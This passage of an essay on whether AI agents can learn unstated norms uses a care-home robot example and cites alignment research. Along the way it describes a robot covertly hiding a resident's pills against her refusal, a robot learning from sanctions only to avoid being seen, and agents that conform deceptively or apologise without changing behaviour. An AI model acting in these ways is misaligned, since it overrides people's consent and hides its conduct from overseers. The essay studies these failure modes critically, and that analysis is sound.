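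The opposing view defines an apology by what it does for people. According to the review, an apology can comfort the person who was wronged, reaffirm the standard the offender broke, and show what to expect in future. A machine could do all of this by acknowledging the harm, explaining it and reliably changing its behaviour. Linguists also group apologies with promises, as acts people perform by saying the words.

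If people value remorse as evidence that the offender will behave better, a record of changed behaviour is stronger evidence, and a machine can provide it without having feelings. But if remorse matters because a wronged person is owed recognition from someone who cares about her, reliable behaviour can't replace it. If a robot interrupts a conversation, most residents would probably accept an acknowledgement, provided the robot goes around them next time. If the robot injures someone, a person from the care home should apologise. In either case, the robot doesn't need to make claims about its feelings.

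The functional view also sets a demanding standard, and the agent that apologised 800 times without sparing the cat doesn't meet it. Nine of the twelve components in the review can be put into words, and a language model can easily write all nine without changing the robot's policy. Words alone can't provide the component called demonstration, which means following through on what the offender promised. Harland and colleagues also warn that too much trust puts users at risk, as could happen if a fluent apology wins back trust in a robot that still brings the wrong pills.

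One safeguard would be to let the robot promise an improvement only after it has passed a test. Engineers could replay the scene in which it interrupted the residents and see whether it now goes around them. If it doesn't, the robot should say so. The apologetic agent does this when it has already given an objective priority and fails again, telling the user that it can't improve any further. Admitting this may restore less trust than a promise would, but it gives the resident a reason to ask the staff to fix the robot.

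## What etiquette shows about values nobody specified

A care home can tolerate a robot that interrupts a few conversations before it learns to go around them, but other things its instructions leave out matter much more. Suppose the manager asks the robot to make sure that residents take their pills on time. One resident, Ruth, keeps refusing hers, and the robot discovers that she swallows them if it hides them in her jam. Hiding the pills achieves what the manager asked for, but nobody told the robot that Ruth should decide what she takes, just as nobody told it not to interrupt conversations.

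If robots can learn manners that nobody wrote down, perhaps they can learn to respect Ruth's refusal in the same way. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Etiquette consists largely of constraints that people expect others to follow although nobody states them.
2. AI agents can learn etiquette from behaviour, language, correction and sanctions.
3. Other unstated human values resemble etiquette in the respects that make etiquette learnable.
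4. Therefore, AI agents can learn those values in the same way.

The description of etiquette is fairly certain. Etiquette books state some of the rules, but no book covers all the exceptions. The claims about learning and resemblance are much less certain.

### The gaps in every instruction

One reason to group manners with weightier values is that both fill gaps in instructions. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function to a contract. A complete contract would specify what a worker receives for every action in every circumstance. Economists and legal scholars have long accepted that such contracts are rarely possible, because people can't foresee everything, drafting takes effort, and courts can't verify some of what matters. Even a simple agreement to deliver peas on Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane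 destroys the crop. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that reward functions have gaps for much the same reasons, so better engineering won't remove them all.

The main example in "Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" is a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room. Later, someone puts a vase in its path. The robot's reward covers only boxes, so it knocks the vase over. A person whose contract mentioned only boxes would walk around the vase, because she would expect to pay for the damage, lose her job or feel ashamed. Her contract has implied terms, which come from the community around her.

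A rule against breaking vases isn't enough for a robot carrying boxes, because whether the vase matters depends on the situation and on what people believe. If the boxes contain equipment that injured people urgently need, nobody will care about the vase. But if those people also believe that breaking it will anger the gods and slow their recovery, the vase matters again. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want machines that can predict what the community around them would condemn, and advise against building in one community's norms.

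The implied terms of a nurse's job range from saying "excuse me" to not deceiving patients, and she learns many of them from the same colleagues. This supports the comparison between etiquette and other values, but it shows only that people can fill gaps in what they are told. People can also turn to lawyers and courts in hard cases. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield leave open whether robots will need institutions of their own for this.

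### A definition that ignores content

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) offers an account of how a newcomer could learn both small and serious norms. It defines a convention as a pattern that people reproduce because of precedent, such as saying "hello" when they answer the phone. If you remembered people always answering with "duck duck duck", you would probably answer that way too.

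On their account, a behaviour is normative when a conventional pattern of sanctioning encourages it or discourages the alternative. Sanctions include approval as well as disapproval. The pattern must also hold among strangers throughout a society, so one family's rule about washing hands doesn't qualify. The care home's rule about the armchair by the window might also be too local to count as a norm, though people would learn it in much the same way.

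The definition doesn't depend on what a norm is about, so it covers table manners and medical consent equally. A sanction also doesn't have to reach the offender. If nurses gossip about a colleague who once hid pills in a patient's food, everyone who hears the story learns something about the norm, so a community can teach a rule even if people seldom break it.

Leibo and colleagues conjecture that newcomers will adopt a community's norms, but only if they recognise which actions are sanctions and respond to situations much as the members do. Even people can misread sanctions. The anthropologist Jean Briggs, who lived with an Inuit group in northern Canada, misunderstood repeated warnings about showing emotion in public, and her hosts had to make their disapproval more and more obvious. A robot may miss far more of these warnings than Briggs did.

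*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the theory, lists five features of human norms that are useful for comparing etiquette with other values: norms depend on context, are largely arbitrary, work automatically, can change quickly, and rely on sanctions. Respect for Ruth's refusal depends on context, since a doctor may have found that she can't make the decision herself. It also comes automatically to a good nurse. But it isn't arbitrary, because hiding the pills takes a choice away from her.

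That difference may help a learner, because someone who understands why people want control over their own bodies could work out that hiding pills is wrong, whereas a newcomer can't work out from looking at an armchair that it is off limits until after lunch. Sanctions are the greater difficulty, because they are much less dependable when nobody sees the offence.

### Three ways to fail

The claim that agents can learn etiquette is only partly true so far, and an agent that breaks a norm may have failed in any of three ways:

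| Failure | What happens with Ruth's pills | Most relevant experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Not knowing the norm | The robot has never learned that residents may refuse treatment | NormGym, *Reading the Room* |
| Not noticing that it applies | The robot knows this but treats the jam as a matter of taste | NormAct, with and without hints |
| Giving it too little weight | The robot sees the conflict and puts punctual pills first | NormAct with the rule stated, though only weakly |

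Any of these problems could cause a low compliance score, and they need different remedies. Telling an agent about a norm helps if it doesn't know the norm, but not if it knows the norm and ranks it too low.

In NormGym, Li and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol did far better once it was told the norm, so its main problem was not knowing the norm. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn and colleagues found a subtler kind of ignorance, in which a newcomer mistook other agents' personal habits for norms. In one case, the only enforced norm was to include a certain symbol, but the newcomer's written version also required a second symbol and the words "side" and "velmish". The newcomer also invented purposes for these habits, such as marking secondary points in lists. Methods that took sanctions into account reduced the copying of habits but did not eliminate it. Wynn and colleagues suggest that future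 systems should check whether a message would still have drawn a sanction without a particular feature.

Both experiments used arbitrary norms, so they are a poor guide to whether models have learned about consent, which people have written about at length. Leibo and colleagues are optimistic that models have such knowledge. They cite an old AI safety problem in which a cleaning robot has to throw away stray sweet wrappers but keep stray phones. Researchers expected the difference to be hard to specify, but a language model can already make the distinction and follow an instruction to behave like a human janitor. They think such systems fail mostly by forgetting their assigned role.

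NormAct suggests that this is half right. The models followed far more norms when Zhao and colleagues pointed out the relevant facts, so they often had the knowledge but didn't use it unprompted. A robot might give an excellent answer about consent and still take someone's jam without asking.

There is least evidence about how much weight models give to norms. Models in NormAct often broke a rule even when they had been given it, but every scene allowed a polite plan that also achieved the goal. Obeying therefore required little sacrifice, and some of these failures may have been due to bad planning rather than bad priorities. A better test would make sure that the model knew the norm and had noticed that it applied, then gradually increase what the model had to give up to obey it.

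Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite work by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom on jobs that combine tasks an employer can measure with tasks she can't. A school that pays teachers according to test scores may get more test preparation and less creative teaching. Similarly, strongly rewarding the robot for delivering pills on time could make it worse at its job as a whole, because respect for residents is harder to measure. Sometimes the remedy is to weaken the reward for the measurable tasks.

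### Rare, hidden and permanent mistakes

A robot can learn etiquette from frequent objections. If it interrupts ten conversations a day and people object to 40% of the interruptions, it receives four objections a day. But if a care home's robot overrides one resident's refusal a year, and people notice one case in ten, it would receive one objection every ten years, on average. Pooling experience from 1,000 such homes would yield about 100 objections a year, though the robots would have to override 1,000 refusals a year to produce them.

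An interrupted conversation can resume, but a robot that reveals a resident's secret can't take it back. In NormGym, models learned mostly from their own violations, which would be irritating in a robot learning to queue but unacceptable in one learning to handle medicines.

One reply is that people learn that poisoning is wrong from stories, laws, training and what happens to others, without having to poison anyone. People also discuss serious prohibitions more than etiquette. A great many training texts mention consent and none mentions the armchair, so language may even teach serious prohibitions better than it teaches etiquette.

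Another reply is that a robot can ask first. Suppose the annoyance of a question scores 1 and the harm of a serious breach scores 1,000. The robot should then ask whenever it thinks the chance of a breach is above 1 in 1,000. For an interruption that scores 5, it should ask only if the chance is above 1 in 5. Caution therefore makes up for some of the missing practice. But this works only after the robot has noticed what is at stake, and a robot that thinks of jam only as a way to make pills taste better sees no breach to ask about.

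Hidden breaches also mislead a robot that learns from sanctions. In the café example, the robot assumed that onlookers object to 90% of breaches and 1% of permitted acts. Suppose it makes the same assumption about pills, starts with a 50% chance that hiding them is forbidden, and hides two doses without objection. It would then estimate the chance that hiding them is forbidden at about 1%. If it knew that people notice and object to only 10% of such breaches, its estimate would be about 45%.

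Even with the right figure, a robot can't use sanctions alone to distinguish "never hide pills" from "never let anyone see you hide pills". Under both rules, hiding pills draws an objection when someone is watching and none when nobody is. More cases won't show the robot which rule is right, so it could learn to conceal what it does.

It would help if a machine counted it as a loss whenever it predicted that a community would judge its action wrongful, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest. They compare this to Adam Smith's "impartial spectator", an imagined observer through whose eyes people judge their own conduct. A robot built this way would consider what the staff would think if they knew about the jam, whether or not they ever found out. However, developers have to choose this design, because the record of sanctions is equally consistent with one that only avoids getting caught.

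Sanctions also require someone who can impose them. Residents can avoid a rude visitor or complain to her family, but they may be unable to avoid the robot that brings their medicine. Residents with dementia may not notice what it does, and staff may not believe them if they complain, so the people most at risk could have the least influence on what the robot learns.

A sanction also has to matter to whoever receives it. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) describes a simulated town where one AI agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions in one study and kept committing crimes, which its prompt had incited it to do.

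### Unjust norms and divided communities

A robot could learn a community's norms perfectly and still behave badly. Leibo and colleagues say that "appropriate" doesn't mean "morally good", since slaveholding societies considered slavery appropriate. They also cite research by Linda Babcock and colleagues, which found that women volunteer for necessary but unrewarding tasks at work more often than men do, are asked to do them more often, and agree more often. A robot that learned from the staff how to choose someone to clear the mugs would probably ask the women.

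Olson's answer was to give the learner moral axioms that its teachers can't overwrite. Those could stop a robot from joining in obvious cruelty, but it's less clear which axiom would apply to the mug requests, since each one seems harmless and only the pattern is unfair.

Another defence of norm learning is that communities correct their own mistakes. A robot that keeps up with changing norms will pick up those corrections, while a robot with fixed values would preserve the mistakes of the year it was programmed. Hadfield (2025), in *Alignment is social*, similarly argues that AI should adapt to changing human norms and that static documents such as constitutions aren't enough.

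But robots that learn norms may also slow changes in those norms. Leibo and colleagues argue that each sanction adds to the precedent for the next one, which is why established norms tend to last. If many care homes used the same robot and it politely corrected anyone who broke a norm, it could greatly strengthen the precedent for norms that people were about to abandon. A robot that follows a doubtful norm without enforcing it would do less damage.

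Communities also disagree, both with each other and among their own members. Some approaches to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably follow human values, assume that this disagreement is shallow. Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" (2004), for example, is roughly what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster, to the extent that their wishes would then agree. Leibo and colleagues doubt that thinking longer would remove most moral disagreement. They argue that societies hold together without a shared goal because courts, legislatures and customs settle conflicts.

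Leibo and colleagues would prefer many AI systems, each suited to its own community, to one that tries to please everybody. This works well for writing assistants, since a comedian and a kindergarten teacher can use different ones. It works less well for a robot in the shared lounge of a care home, where some residents want it to stop and chat and others want it to keep quiet. Because the residents disagree, the robot can't learn the right answer by watching them more carefully. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that any decision about a shared system creates losers as well as winners, and they stress keeping the losers engaged. The care home could do this by holding a regular meeting at which residents can reopen a decision about the robot.

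### Obeying without caring

The experiments on learning norms score what an agent does or writes, and none measures its motive. Three robots could leave Ruth's jam alone for very different reasons. One wants her to decide for herself, another predicts that staff would condemn the trick, and the third does what nurses in its training text usually do. Observers who see only this behaviour can't tell the robots apart, for the same reason that a robot can't work out what people want from their actions alone.

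In *Reading the Room*, Wynn and colleagues warn that getting better at picking up unstated conventions could also make it easier for AI systems to conform deceptively or manipulate people. Good manners are evidence that a system can learn a community's norms, but much weaker evidence that it has good intentions toward the community's members.

*Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) studies groups of language-model agents in a public goods game, where each player decides how much to pay into a common pot. It tries to make the agents' expectations observable as well as their choices, which is closer to Bicchieri's definition of a norm. But an agent's expectations about others still don't show what it would do if nobody else had any expectations. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) argues that researchers usually build human ideas about norms into their agents or test for human abilities, which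 limits what they can find. For example, a test for human-like caring could miss whatever a machine has instead.

Motive matters most in cases that a norm doesn't clearly cover. Suppose a robot has learned not to drive between people who are talking, and two residents are using sign language. A robot that cares about not disturbing them will go around, while one that only follows the rule may drive between them because it hears nobody talking. Norms also developed around human abilities. Nobody minds if a visitor overhears a conversation in the lounge, partly because she will forget most of it. A robot that stored every word for ten years might break no existing rule and still take away privacy that residents had always assumed they had.

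The 2026 version of Leibo and colleagues' theory holds that people mostly act by completing patterns, much as a language model does. In effect, they ask what someone like them does in a situation like this. That would explain why people enforce norms that they struggle to justify. Leibo and colleagues consider this simpler than theories in which sanctions change people's payoffs, as in the washing-up game. That is debatable, because their theory starts with a mind that already contains something like a large language model trained on a whole culture. But if the theory is right, a robot that follows etiquette without caring about its purpose is doing what people do most of the time.

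That is probably good enough for etiquette, but many people would want more for more important values. The blog post *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* responds to the economist Robin Hanson, who holds that shared laws matter more than shared values. The post argues that an AI which wanted people to have what they value would, in principle, be far better than one that merely traded with them.

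Goodwill can lead a robot to do the wrong thing. A robot that cared about Ruth's health would have more reason to hide her pills than one that didn't. Norms about consent exist partly to restrain people who mean well, so a robot with good motives would still need to follow them.

### Roles and norms instead of preferences

If so much of what people want from one another takes the form of norms, developers may be wrong to aim AI systems at individual preferences. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that they are. Preferences change over time and may come from addiction or pressure, and people can't always rank their options. Ruth might refuse her pills this morning and wish tonight that she had taken them. A robot that tries to satisfy her preferences has to decide which of the two to follow.

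Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would align each system with standards suited to its role. A good assistant, for example, helps someone make an informed choice when the options are hard to compare, rather than assuming it knows what she wants. It may also refuse to harm others on her behalf. By this standard, the robot should tell Ruth what the pills are for, accept her answer and let a nurse know. The people affected would negotiate the standards, ideally until nobody could reasonably reject them.

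Companies commonly train chatbots by asking people to rate the chatbots' answers, and describe this as learning human preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that the raters are usually judging whether an answer is helpful or harmless, so they are applying a standard rather than reporting what they would like for themselves. If most raters don't recognise an insult aimed at a minority, simply pooling their judgements will teach the chatbot that the insult is harmless. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more say to the people a harm would affect most.

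Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, extend the case to institutions. On social media, a user's wish for meaningful connection becomes an engagement score for the software, a count of daily users for the company and quarterly revenue for investors. A care home could make a similar mistake by turning residents' wish for company into minutes of contact with the robot. They also find plain-text statements of values inadequate, because vague principles fail in new situations and the text can end up including slogans. They want "thick" models, which record why people hold a value and how it relates to other values, and so can distinguish it from a passing craving. They concede that this approach is still mostly theoretical and has few implementations.

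People may not agree on the standards, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that they can agree on a few norms more easily than on a ranking of every possible outcome. When a system barely affects anyone else, people who disagree can each use their own standards. When negotiation is impractical, a system could follow the norms people would agree to if they did negotiate.

The first two replies are reasonable, but the third brings back much of the original difficulty. Somebody has to work out what Ruth, her daughter and the night staff would accept under fair conditions, and none of them has ever been in that negotiation. This is at least as hard as inferring what they prefer. "A good assistant" is also an incomplete instruction.

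Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also grant that many existing norms are oppressive, and see this as a reason not to trust the preferences those norms have shaped. It is equally a reason not to copy the norms. They aim for standards that people would accept in a fair negotiation, whereas a robot that learns by watching a lounge picks up whatever norms the people there enforce. These norms may match those standards for queues and armchairs, where hardly anyone has a reason to object, but are less likely to match where one group has power over another, as staff have over residents. A care home could reasonably let its robot learn about the armchair by watching, but settle the rule about hidden pills in a meeting that includes the residents.
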